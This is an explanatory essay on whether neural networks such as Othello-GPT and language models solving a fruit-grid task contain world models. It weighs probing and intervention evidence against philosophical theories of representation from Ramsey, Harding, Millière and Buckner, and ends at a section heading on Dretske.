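# Structural-resemblance and use-based theories of representation applied to world models in neural networks

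## The claim to be judged and the terms it needs

In research on artificial neural networks, a world model is something inside a network that stands for the situation behind the network's input, such as the position on a game board or the layout of a town. Nobody can spot one by inspection, because the inside of a network is a very large collection of numbers. Researchers who report a world model have usually trained a small classifier to read the situation from those numbers, found that it is much more accurate than chance, and concluded that the network models that part of the world. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, drew this conclusion about a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Other groups have since looked for models of chessboards, mazes and real geography inside other networks. Whether the conclusion follows depends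 on what it takes for one thing to represent another, which philosophers have debated for much longer and have not settled.

Testing what a network can do will not settle whether it has a world model, so researchers are interested in what happens between input and output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table. The program never errs, but it would be odd to credit it with a model of the game. Success can also depend on how a question is worded. In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Yildirim and Paul asked the language model GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out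 of ten.

### A grid of fruit

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, make the claim using examples small enough to follow in full. In one set-up, they put the name of a fruit on each square of a four-by-four grid and have a program wander over it one step at a time, listing the fruits it crosses. A language model gets the list of 48 to 80 names, then a few solved examples such as "lime" to "fig", and then a single fruit whose partner it must supply. The partner is always the fruit two squares to the right, but nothing in the prompt mentions a grid. In one prompt the question is "pear" and the answer is "cucumber", but the walk reaches pear only from lemon and goes straight back to lemon, so the model can't copy the answer from any stretch of the list. If the model does answer correctly, a natural explanation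 is that it has somehow arranged the fruits by their positions on the grid.

The language model here is a sequence-prediction network, trained to take any run of text and assign a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words. In an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), *The Philosophy of Language Models*, such a network might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every token's list using information from earlier tokens and passes on a new list of the same length. This is how the list for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can come to carry information about the class.

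The list for one token at one layer is an **activation vector**. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the smallest of the three models that Matsutani and colleagues examined most closely, each activation vector has 2,560 numbers, so the word "berry" has one list of 2,560 numbers at layer 20 and another at layer 21. Because "berry" appears several times in a walk, the researchers average its vectors at each layer into one. An **activation pattern** is the set of states that one layer takes across many inputs.

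A **probe** is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to read off a property they have chosen. Here the property is which fruits are neighbours. The probe multiplies each fruit's vector *h* by a table of weights *W* to get just two numbers, *z* = *W*ᵀ*h*, which one could plot as a point on a sheet of paper. It then gives the probability that fruits *u* and *v* are neighbours as

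*p*(*u*, *v*) = σ(β − ‖*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵥ‖²)

where ‖*z*ᵤ − *z*ᵥ‖ is the distance between the two points, β is an offset that training adjusts, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Points that lie close together count as neighbours. The probe can succeed only if some flat view of those 2,560-dimensional vectors looks roughly like the grid, and it does succeed: it ranks neighbouring pairs above other pairs at well over the coin-toss rate, which is about the rate it manages when the researchers feed it random numbers in place of activations.

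An **intervention** is a deliberate change to activations during a run, made to see how the output changes. Matsutani and colleagues take the two directions that the probe found and set every fruit's value along each one to the average over all the fruits, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The probe then places every fruit at the same point. Because the same information may also lie in other directions, the researchers train a new probe on what remains, erase again, and repeat. As a control, they remove pieces of the same size in random directions. Erasing the grid harms the answers more than random erasure does, so the size of the removal alone does not explain the harm. As the researchers stress, the control does not rule out that the erasure also removed other information that matters to the task.

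Another of their results is a reason to keep the two tests apart. The models answer better when the prompt opens with complete solved puzzles from other grids, where the fruits sit in different places. The probe reads the layout about equally well with or without those puzzles, but erasing the layout does more harm, relative to the control, when they are included. A probe can evidently find a layout that contributes rather little to what the network does next.

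### Two meanings of "representation"

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a representation in machine learning as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. By that standard, every activation vector in the fruit experiment is a representation even before anyone probes it, and so is the state of an early layer that reacts to edges in a photograph. Landau and Keren defend this usage as a working vocabulary, and there is nothing wrong with it, but it is too broad to support conclusions about what a network takes the world to be like.

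Philosophers ask for more, above all that a representation be capable of being wrong. A map can be wrong about its region, whereas smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings about a tree's age, without being capable of error. This distinction is common among philosophers, but neuroscientists and psychologists seem to share computer scientists' looser usage, judging by *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), a survey completed by 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. In one scenario, a brain area that responds to faces responds on one occasion to a house. The neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to call that response an error, while the philosophers were less reluctant. In another scenario, the scientists gave answers near the middle of the scale when asked whether brain activity "represents"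 a face, though they readily agreed that it "responds to" one.

Error matters because representations are supposed to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. A walker may reach the station because her map is right, or end up at a river with no bridge because it is wrong. If no state of a network could count as wrong, "the network represents the grid" would add little to "this state causes that output". A worry of this kind underlies the philosopher William Ramsey's job-description challenge, which is to show that a state plays a recognisably representational role and is more than a link in a causal chain.

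Matsutani and colleagues say that a language model contains a world model if a relevant property of the world is recoverable from its internal representations and those representations causally contribute to its predictions. This definition is stricter than the engineers' everyday sense, but more lenient than the philosophers' because it does not require that a representation can be wrong. They also apply the term "world representation" to any subspace that a linear probe can decode, without the causal requirement. Millière and Buckner argue that a successful probe and a successful intervention do not by themselves show that a state can be correct or incorrect, which also requires a theory of what the state is supposed to do. Some authors reserve the word "representation" for states that a creature can summon in conscious planning or imagination, unprompted by its surroundings. On that view,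 there is nothing to judge in a language model. Most naturalistic philosophers, including Millière and Buckner, treat the question as empirical.

### Vehicle, content, target, consumer

A paper street map illustrates the remaining terms. The **vehicle** is the physical thing that does the representing, in this case ink on paper. The **target** is the thing represented, in this case the town. The **content** is the condition the town must meet for the map to be correct, for instance that Mill Lane joins the High Street just north of the church. If the council builds over Mill Lane, the ink and the content stay the same, but the map is now wrong. The **consumer** is the walker, who takes the map as input and acts on it by turning left at the church.

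Content and target are easy to confuse. Two maps of the same town have the same target, but they differ in content if only one of them shows Mill Lane.

In the fruit experiment, the candidate vehicle is how the fruits' vectors lie relative to one another in the activations at some layer. Its content might be that berry is next to cucumber. The consumer would be whichever later part of the network takes those vectors as input and produces the answer. The researcher with the probe is not the consumer, since a probe can read information that the network doesn't use, just as foresters can read tree rings that the tree doesn't use.

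The target is harder to identify. There was no orchard, and the grid existed only in the program that produced the walks. The pattern could be about the grid, or about the list of names and which of them tend to follow which. Millière and Buckner raise a similar doubt about grammar. Probes and interventions give good evidence that language models represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, but grammatical number is a property of the text. This leaves open whether a network trained on text can have states about anything outside the text.

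### The minimal definition of a world model

The term "world model" has stronger and weaker senses. Yildirim and Paul use a stronger sense from cognitive science, in which a world model captures in abstract form how real processes work, as a physics engine captures how objects move, and people use such models to reason and plan. Millière and Buckner build on this but define a world model more modestly, as a representation of the entities, relations or processes in a system's environment that preserves their structure and affects the system's behaviour.

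The definition has two clauses, and a network can satisfy one without the other. The *structure-preserving* clause requires a mapping from internal states to external items under which relations among the states match relations among the items. Yildirim and Paul use the mathematical term homomorphism for this. On the street map, points stand for places, and lines meet where streets meet. The map can leave out trees, hills and residents' names, as long as what it keeps stays in the right relations. In the fruit experiment, the clause requires vectors for neighbouring fruits to lie close together on the probe's plan.

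Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a formal version of a closely related idea, with a robot vacuum cleaner as the example. Let *w* be the state of a living room, α the camera that turns the room into an image, *f*₁ the robot's network up to a certain layer, and φ the operation of marking the robot's position on a floor plan. The layer contains a world model if there is a simple function *g* such that

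*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

for every state of the room. In other words, photographing the room, running the network as far as that layer and reading the layer with *g* produces the same mark as looking at the room and marking the plan by hand. The function *g* is the probe. Both *g* and φ have to be simple, because otherwise one could pick any *g* at all and define φ as whatever it happened to read out. In practice the two sides agree only approximately.

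That equation does not cover the layers after *f*₁, but the *behaviourally effective* clause does. Millière and Buckner read the clause strictly, as requiring that the system's success at its task depend on the correspondence. Showing that a change to the activations changes the output is not enough, since many such changes do. They need the strict reading because structural correspondences are everywhere and easy to find.

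Millière and Buckner define a world model as a *representation* that meets both conditions, and they use the word in the philosophers' sense. The definition is much easier to satisfy if the reader takes "representation" in the engineers' sense.

### Resemblance, use and the order of the questions

Resemblance theories hold that a vehicle represents its target by sharing its structure, as the lines on a map share the structure of the streets. Because shared structure is easy to find, the versions considered here also require the system to exploit the resemblance, using the vehicle as a stand-in for the target.

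Use-based theories explain a vehicle's content by how its consumer, the system that uses it, operates. In the version associated with Ruth Millikan, the content depends on what has to be the case for the consumer to succeed at what evolution or learning has shaped it to do. The vehicle need not resemble what it represents. A fire bell does not resemble a fire, for example, but people still respond to it by leaving the building. Nicholas Shea's theory draws on both resemblance and use, so the evidence does not divide neatly between the two families of theories.

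Anyone judging a claim about a world model can take the questions in this order, since a bad answer early on often makes the later ones idle:

1. What can a probe decode from the activations, and how much of the work is the probe's own?
2. What job must a state do to deserve the name "representation"?
3. Do relations among the internal states preserve relations among things in the world?
4. Does the network use that correspondence, so that its success depends on it?
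5. Which part of the network is the consumer, and what function has training given to the state?
6. What is the state about, and under what circumstances would it be wrong?
7. Does all this amount to a model, or only to a collection of separate representations and rules of thumb?

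## Decoding the pattern: what a probe shows and what it leaves open

Othello is a board game for two players, black and white, on an eight-by-eight grid. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the middle. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc stays on its square for the rest of the game, but may change colour many times. Anyone with a list of the moves can therefore read off which squares are full, but has to replay the game to tell which discs are black.

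Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simple but it has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. Their experiments and the follow-ups show unusually clearly how much researchers can learn from a probe and how easily it can mislead them.

### The Othello network and its probes

The network, Othello-GPT, is a small language model with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The tokens are just index numbers, so the input doesn't show that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained two copies to predict the next move, one on tournament games from a collection of about 140,000 and the other on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves.

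The synthetic copy's top prediction is an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the tournament copy's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. A network trained on the rest made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on games that were not in its training data.

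They then trained a probe for each square to say whether it was empty, black or white. They tried linear probes, which use a single table of weights like the probe in the fruit experiment, and non-linear probes, which add a layer of hidden units and can therefore combine several pieces of information before they answer. The lowest error rates at any layer were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Tournament games | Synthetic games |
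|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. The linear probes do much better, but they do nearly as well on the untrained network as on the trained ones. Only the non-linear probes do clearly better on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but in a form that is non-linear "in an essential way".

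### Changing one disc

To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, Li and colleagues also edited the activations. Suppose a partial game leaves a white disc on E6, and they want the network to continue as if it were black. They take the activation vector *x* for the latest move and calculate how the probe's error, measured against the altered board *B*′, would change with each of the 512 numbers. Then they shift the numbers a small step in the direction that reduces the error,

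*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

where *p*(*x*) is the probe's answer, *L* its error and α the size of the step. They repeat this until the probe reports a black disc on E6.

Editing a single layer is not enough, because later layers also use the vectors for earlier moves, which still contain some information about the original game. In one example, the next layer turned the flipped disc back to its true colour. The researchers therefore repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth.

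If the altered board has *N* legal moves, the researchers take the network's top *N* predictions and count the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. Every illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so each wrong move counts as two errors. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contain 2.68 errors on average without an edit. With the edit, they contain 0.12, or about one wrong move in every seventeen cases.

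A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. These boards are more informative than the ordinary ones, because training can't have taught the network which moves go with them. The procedure adjusts the numbers only to change the probe's answer, without using the network's predictions. So many small adjustments might have some effect other than changing a disc, but it would be a strange coincidence for the predictions to change to the right moves unless the later layers used roughly the same information as the probe.

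Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the synthetic copy, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that make the move legal. In the tournament copy, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

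Within a year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the conclusion that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they probed the same synthetic network using the labels "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe reads the board with up to 99.6% accuracy. With "black" and "white", a linear probe reaches at most 75%, and a non-linear one at most 98.7%.

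The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Suppose some direction in the activations has a positive value when a disc belongs to the player to move and a negative value when it belongs to the opponent. A positive value then means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for "black" has to give that direction a single fixed weight, so a weight that improves its predictions on one player's turns worsens them on the other's. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining the direction with information about whose turn it is.

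The error rates of the failed linear probes suggest that they detected little more than which squares were occupied. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' probing data are empty. A probe that always distinguished empty from occupied squares but guessed the colour at random would misclassify about half of the remaining 47%, giving an error rate of about 23.5%. Their linear probes on the trained networks have similar error rates, between 20.4% and 24.3%.

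Editing is also simpler with the right labels. Nanda and colleagues switch a disc from one player to the other by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations. This leaves 0.10 errors per case, about the same as with the more elaborate method. They also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which leaves 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit. Such a simple edit has less room for unintended effects, so it is better evidence that the network's later layers use these directions.

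Other evidence suggests that "mine" and "yours" are the network's own categories, not just convenient ones for the researchers. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, draw only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's. Unexpectedly, the network also encodes which discs have just flipped.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, which matters most for interpreting negative results. When a probe fails, the information may be absent, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels. They also doubt whether "linear" always has a clear meaning. Suppose a neuron in a network that calculates gravitational forces tracks the square of the distance between two bodies. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance. But Newton's law uses the squared distance, so one could equally call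 it a linear representation of the quantity that matters.

### Seven more networks

The Othello result does not depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the same game collections. When trained on the full synthetic set, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary language gave no consistent advantage and often made performance worse. Networks trained on tournament games did much worse when they had to predict two moves in a row. Among those without language pretraining, the error rate rose from 3.6–5.7% to 21.9–28.1%.

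Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because they can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how the information is arranged as a whole, so they compare the networks with each other instead. They look for a linear map from one network's activations to another's, with or without matched pairs, and then measure how closely the two sets align. They report accuracy of up to 99% without pairs and very similar board features across the networks, and consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

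The agreement between the networks is good evidence that different architectures arrive at a similar arrangement, so the first result was probably not a quirk of Othello-GPT. But it seems to be weaker evidence that they represent the board, because the networks all learned from the same lists of moves and might line up because they organise *moves* in the same way. To support the link to the board, Yuan and Søgaard also point to plots of the networks' move vectors, in which they find the board's spatial layout. These plots may show where the squares lie relative to each other, but they don't show which discs are black at a given moment. The probes and edits are still better evidence for that.

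### What a low loss proves

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Probes are most directly relevant to the first, the information criterion. A pattern meets it if and only if someone can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on inputs outside its training set is below some threshold.

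The reasoning behind the criterion comes from information theory. Let *Z* be the state of one square and *h* the activation vector. The entropy *H*(*Z*) is the average uncertainty about the square before one looks at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information between them is the reduction in uncertainty:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

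Nobody can calculate *H*(*Z* | *h*) directly for a real network, but the probe's loss puts a ceiling on it. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability that the probe gave to the true state. A probe that always gives the true state a probability of 87% has a loss of about 0.2 bits. The expected loss breaks down into two parts,

loss = *H*(*Z* | *h*) + *D*

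where *D* measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best ones that anybody could derive from *h*. *D* is never negative, so the loss is at least as large as *H*(*Z* | *h*). Putting the loss in its place gives

*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss

If a square is equally likely to be empty, black or white, its entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 1.585 − 0.2 = 1.385 bits about the square. In real games the three states are not equally likely. If 53% of squares are empty and the two colours share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 1.47 bits, and with the same loss the activations carry at least about 1.27 bits. A low loss is weaker evidence for a skewed property because the property is easier to guess. The calculation uses the loss rather than the error rate, because a probe can name the right state nearly every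 time and still have a high loss if it is extremely confident when it is wrong.

The formula gives only a minimum for the information in the activations, so a poor probe doesn't show that the information is absent. For example, a linear probe for "black" and "white" has a high loss on Othello-GPT, even though the activations carry that information.

Harding attributes the information to the whole pattern rather than to any single vector, because a message is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. A vector of 512 numbers carries information about a disc on E6 only as one of the many vectors that the layer produces for different games and that the probe learns to tell apart.

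In a later version of the paper, Harding argues that a successful probe shows more than a correlation. Nicholas Shea's theory of representation requires *exploitable* information, which is a correlation that holds across a range of cases for a single underlying reason rather than by coincidence. Harding takes success on unseen inputs as a sign of such a reason. The inference is plausible for Othello, where the rules connect the moves to the board. It is less safe when the unseen inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, since both may contain the same misleading cue. For example, a probe for the sentiment of film reviews might succeed on new reviews just by detecting exclamation marks.

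### The moves already contain the board

A more basic problem with the Information criterion is that a plain list of moves can satisfy it. The moves, together with the rules, determine the state of every square. If *X* is the list of moves, then *H*(*Z* | *X*) = 0, and the list carries the full 1.585 bits about the square in the worked example. A layer of the network can carry less information about the board than the list does, but not more, because each layer is computed from the list.

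As Harding acknowledges, if the moves can be recovered from a layer's activations, the board can be too, whether or not the network has done anything like working out the position. Activations preserve their inputs almost completely, so a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task by itself. With enough hidden units and training games, a probe could in principle learn to replay Othello from the moves, and would then decode the board correctly from any layer that preserved them.

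Training can still change how easily a probe can extract the board. A scoresheet and a photograph of the final position both let someone answer "what colour is E6?", but with the scoresheet they have to replay the moves to find out. The interesting claim about Othello-GPT is that its middle layers are more like the photograph. The bound on mutual information can't support that claim. To support it, we need to measure how much of the computation the probe does.

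### Three ways to keep the probe honest

The simplest remedy is to limit the probe. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, so it can't replay a game. If it finds the board anyway, earlier layers must have computed most of it. Harding adds that a probe can stand in for the way the rest of the network reads the activations, and that it does this badly if it has abilities the later layers lack. But which probes are good stand-ins is an open question. The later layers of a language model are themselves nonlinear, and there is no agreed point at which a probe becomes too powerful. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they gave their probes more hidden units. Too strict a limit can also make a probe miss information that the network has, as happened with the linear probes for "black" and "white".

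A second remedy is the *control task*, which Harding takes from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The researcher gives each type of input a fixed, random label, so that no rule connects inputs to labels. For example, "run" might always be labelled an adjective and "table" a verb. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising the labels. The researcher discards any kind of probe that can do so, since its success on the real task might also come from memorisation.

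Control tasks are better at detecting probes that memorise than probes that calculate. Learning the rules of Othello would not help a probe predict random labels, which follow no rule, but on the real task the probe would still be working out the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. The method is also harder to apply to Othello than to words, because words recur and long games hardly ever do. A researcher would have to attach the random labels to something that does recur, such as the latest move.

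The third remedy is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network scrambles the list of moves without having learned anything about Othello, so any accuracy there comes from the probe and the moves themselves. At the seventh layer, the non-linear probe has an error rate of 26.2% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. This is the strongest reason to think that the probe did not work out the board by itself, since it should then have done much better on the scrambled moves.

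The comparison is still imperfect. A random network may scramble the moves in a way that makes them hard to use, while a trained one may only arrange them neatly, leaving the probe to compute the board from them. The difference between the two shows that training made the board easier to decode, but not exactly how much of the board the network itself had computed. Probes on the random network also picked up some of the board's structure. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights with one point per square, the plot for the random network was a somewhat jumbled version of the board's grid.

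Baselines also vary between studies. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe on an untrained network is right 71% to 73% of the time. Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%, although always answering "empty" should do better than that. The two results cannot both describe what a well-trained probe can do with random activations, so a probe on a trained network should be compared only with an untrained baseline from the same study, using the same labels and the same training.

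### Learned, emergent and causal

The 2025 definition of "world model" by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg includes several of these precautions. Its core is the equation from the robot vacuum cleaner example, *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*), which they draw as a diagram with two rows. The upper row runs from the input to the activations and then to the output, and the lower row runs from the world to a simplified model of it. The observation α leads up from the world to the input, and the probe *g* leads down from the activations to the model. The equation requires the route through the input and activations to give the same result as the direct route from the world to the model, φ.

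In Othello, the world is a game in progress, the observation is writing down the moves, and the input is the resulting list. The model is a board with each of its 64 squares marked "mine", "yours" or "empty". The other route, φ, is to look at the board and note the position. The two routes very nearly agree, at 99.6% accuracy, so Othello-GPT meets the definition. How good the approximation has to be depends on the context. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat an imperfect match as evidence for a world model that explains only part of what the network does.

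The equation alone admits trivial cases. If a simple function can read the model directly from the input, finding the model in the activations is not evidence that the network learned it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model **learned** only if no such function exists. They apply the same standard of simplicity to the input and the activations, so if the probe is linear, no linear function of the input may recover the model.

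This condition often matters. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many things, including geography, so it is harder to show that the maps of places and dates researchers have decoded from language models are learned. The same problem arises with dynamical systems, such as a set of coupled pendulums. Suppose a network receives a single measurement from the system at each moment, and its activations turn out to mirror the motion of the whole system. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that, under mild conditions, a long enough run of successive measurements already mirrors the whole system, so the match alone does not show that the network learned this structure.

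Only part of the board state decoded from Othello-GPT is learned. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, since it depends only on whether that square appears in the move list. Nanda and colleagues found that the probe's "empty" direction is close to the opposite of what the first layer writes when someone plays on a square, and that the probe can tell empty from occupied squares 98.9% of the time partway through the first layer. Decoding where the discs are therefore shows little about what the network has learned. Decoding who owns them shows more, because ownership depends on every capture so far and can't be computed as a weighted sum of the moves. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest comparing the trained layers with a random function, which is essentially the untrained-network baseline. Disc ownership also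 counts as learned on that test.

A world model can also be trivial relative to the network's output. A network whose task is to report the sentiment of a text will obviously contain information about sentiment somewhere. So Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model **emergent** only if no simple function can recover it from the output. They do not mean that it appears suddenly during training, which is another common meaning of the word.

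Calling Othello-GPT's board representation emergent is a reasonable inference from the rules of the game. An ideal version of the synthetic network would give equal probability to every legal move and none to the rest. Occupied squares and empty squares where no capture is possible would both get zero, and many different positions allow exactly the same moves, so the whole board could not be recovered from the output. This argument weakens for empty squares late in the game, because more of them become legal moves. Training the same probe on the 60 output probabilities and comparing it with the probes on the inner layers would test the inference directly.

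The remaining condition is that the network uses the world model. A world model is **causal** if it accounts for some aspect of the output, so that changing the model in the activations predictably changes that aspect. It is **causally complete** if it determines the whole output. The edits to single discs are good evidence that the board in Othello-GPT is causal with respect to legal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing whether a model is causal on activations that no real input produces, and the experiments with impossible boards come close to such a test.

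It is much more doubtful that the network always derives its moves from the board. If it did, the board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves were readable first, and this became more common as the game went on. The board still mattered at that stage, because changing a disc changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors per case against 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding a legal move, some of which do not need the whole board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that it also relies on a variety of brittle rules of thumb.

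For them, a world model does not have to be causal. They describe a network whose activations fall into two parts. One part contains a perfect model of the world, but the later layers read only the other part. Deleting the model would not change the network's behaviour. By their definition, the network still contains a world model, and a learned and emergent one if the model is in neither the input nor the output. Millière and Buckner's stricter definition would exclude it. When a paper reports that a network "contains a world model", the reader has to check which definition it uses, because a probe and a good baseline are enough to meet the weaker one.

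## Saying what job a representation must do

Requiring that a network use a pattern rules out idle patterns, but many things carry information and affect what happens next without representing anything. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. A probe on the pin could report the trigger's position almost perfectly, and releasing the pin by other means would still fire the gun, but nobody would say that the gun contains a model of its trigger.

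Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, used the firing pin to argue that much of cognitive science had stopped explaining the mind by representations without noticing. He thinks *classical* theories, which treat the mind as something like a computer program that works on symbols, need representations. *Connectionist* theories, which explain the mind by networks of simple connected units, took the word from classical theories but in his view have little use for it. He compares them to Copernicus's astronomy. In Ptolemy's astronomy, solid spheres held the stars in position as they circled the Earth. Copernicus kept the spheres even though he had the Earth turn instead, so the stars no longer needed anything to hold them.

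### The job-description challenge

*Demands on a representational theory*, the book's opening chapter, argues that anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to explain, in physical or computational terms, what the state does that makes it serve as one. Suppose a biologist claims to have found a pump in some organ and, when asked how it pumps, replies that it absorbs a chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so the biologist has found something more like a sponge. Ramsey suspects that many of the states cognitive scientists call representations likewise do some job other than representing.

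To meet the challenge, a theory must explain how a state serves as a representation, not just where it gets its content. A compass needle means north because its position reliably depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because travellers use it to find their way. Someone could understand the magnetism fully without knowing that people navigate by the needle. Ramsey thinks researchers can leave the origin of content to philosophers for now, but if they can't explain how a state serves as a representation, they have no reason to call their theory representational.

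A traveller reads a compass, but nobody inside a brain or a network reads its states. A theory of how those states represent can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can bring the reader back by positing an inner part that "interprets" the state, without explaining how it does so. Or it can describe a process so ordinary that a great many machines would count as representing something. Ramsey argues that Ruth Millikan's theory, at least on one reading, makes the first mistake, because it relies on consumers that treat a state as indicating something but does not explain what consuming a state amounts to inside a cognitive system. He argues that Fred Dretske's theory makes the second.

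Ramsey asks whether treating a state as a representation helps to explain what the system does. He admits that this is not a sharp test and that applying it takes judgement. We can always describe a rock as believing that it should sit still, or a computer in purely physical terms, so being able to use or avoid representational language doesn't show whether a system has representations.

### Two jobs that Ramsey accepts

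Ramsey examines four notions of representation and accepts two, both from classical theories. In an **input-output representation**, a state represents because it is the input or output of some smaller computation. Classical theories explain a complicated ability by breaking it down into simpler ones. For example, a machine might multiply 3 by 4 by passing numbers to a part that adds. That part is an adder only if the states it receives and produces stand for numbers, so the explanation needs representations wherever one part passes a result to another. The explanation is correct only if the machine really does multiply by adding, and correct answers from a neural network would not show that one of its layers contains an adder.

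An **S-representation** is a state that represents by being part of a model that stands in for something. One of Ramsey's examples is a family tree, which lets people find out how two relatives are connected by tracing lines instead of searching through birth records. The marks stand for people because the whole diagram stands in for the family. Many classical theories hold that the brain solves problems similarly, by building a model of some domain and working on the model.

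A family tree still needs an intelligent reader. To show that an S-representation can work without one, Ramsey adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins, in which a grooved card steers a car through an S-shaped course. As the car moves forward, a small rudder travels along the groove, and the rudder's angle sets the angle of the front wheels. The car gets through without sensing the walls because the groove bends in the same way as the course, and the rudder reaches each bend when the car does.

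Another of Ramsey's cars has rods on its sides. When a wall pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns away from the wall. He first imagines both cars with drivers, who rely on these different strategies, and then removes the drivers. Without a driver, the rods look like ordinary mechanical links between the wall and the wheels, whereas the groove still does what a map does.

A sceptic could describe the grooved card as a series of pushes too. That description would be accurate but would leave out why those pushes get the car through this particular course. To explain that, we have to compare the shape of the groove with the shape of the course. For the rods, we only have to explain what happens whenever a wall touches a rod.

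### Two that he rejects

Ramsey calls an indicator a **receptor**, a state that reliably responds to a condition and represents it, if at all, by doing so. The notion is popular in neuroscience. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists states that it is supposed to cover, such as edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in a frog's brain and the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects prey.

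The notion also covers the firing pin, which reliably responds to the trigger. By the same reasoning, smoke would represent fire, and rusting iron would represent water and oxygen. Ramsey finds this absurd. He argues that a thing that responds to a condition and passes on the effect does the job of a relay, and that the explanation would lose nothing if all talk of information were dropped. *Representation Re-construed* accepts that the consequences are absurd but questions whether cognitive scientists rely on such a crude notion when they call something a representation.

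The other notion that Ramsey rejects is **tacit representation**, in which information is supposed to lie in the way a whole system is built, with no single part corresponding to any one thing the system knows. In a neural network, this mostly means the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how each layer transforms its input. Ramsey objects that saying a network's weights encode the rules of chess, for instance, only redescribes what the network is disposed to do. Rubber, for example, is disposed to bounce but contains no knowledge of bouncing.

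The claim that a network's weights represent something therefore needs a separate argument from the claim that its activations do. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, distinguishes the contents that a network stores in its weights from the contents of the activation vectors that pass through it. The probes on Othello-GPT read activations, so they don't show that the weights represent the rules of Othello, even though the weights produce the activations.

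In a review of the book, the philosopher Mark Sprevak explains that Ramsey would have researchers speak of causal relays and dispositions instead of these supposed representations, and otherwise carry on much as before. Ramsey thinks that many of the theories might still work once researchers stop describing them in terms of representation, and he is not claiming that the theories are false.

### Dretske's indicators with a function

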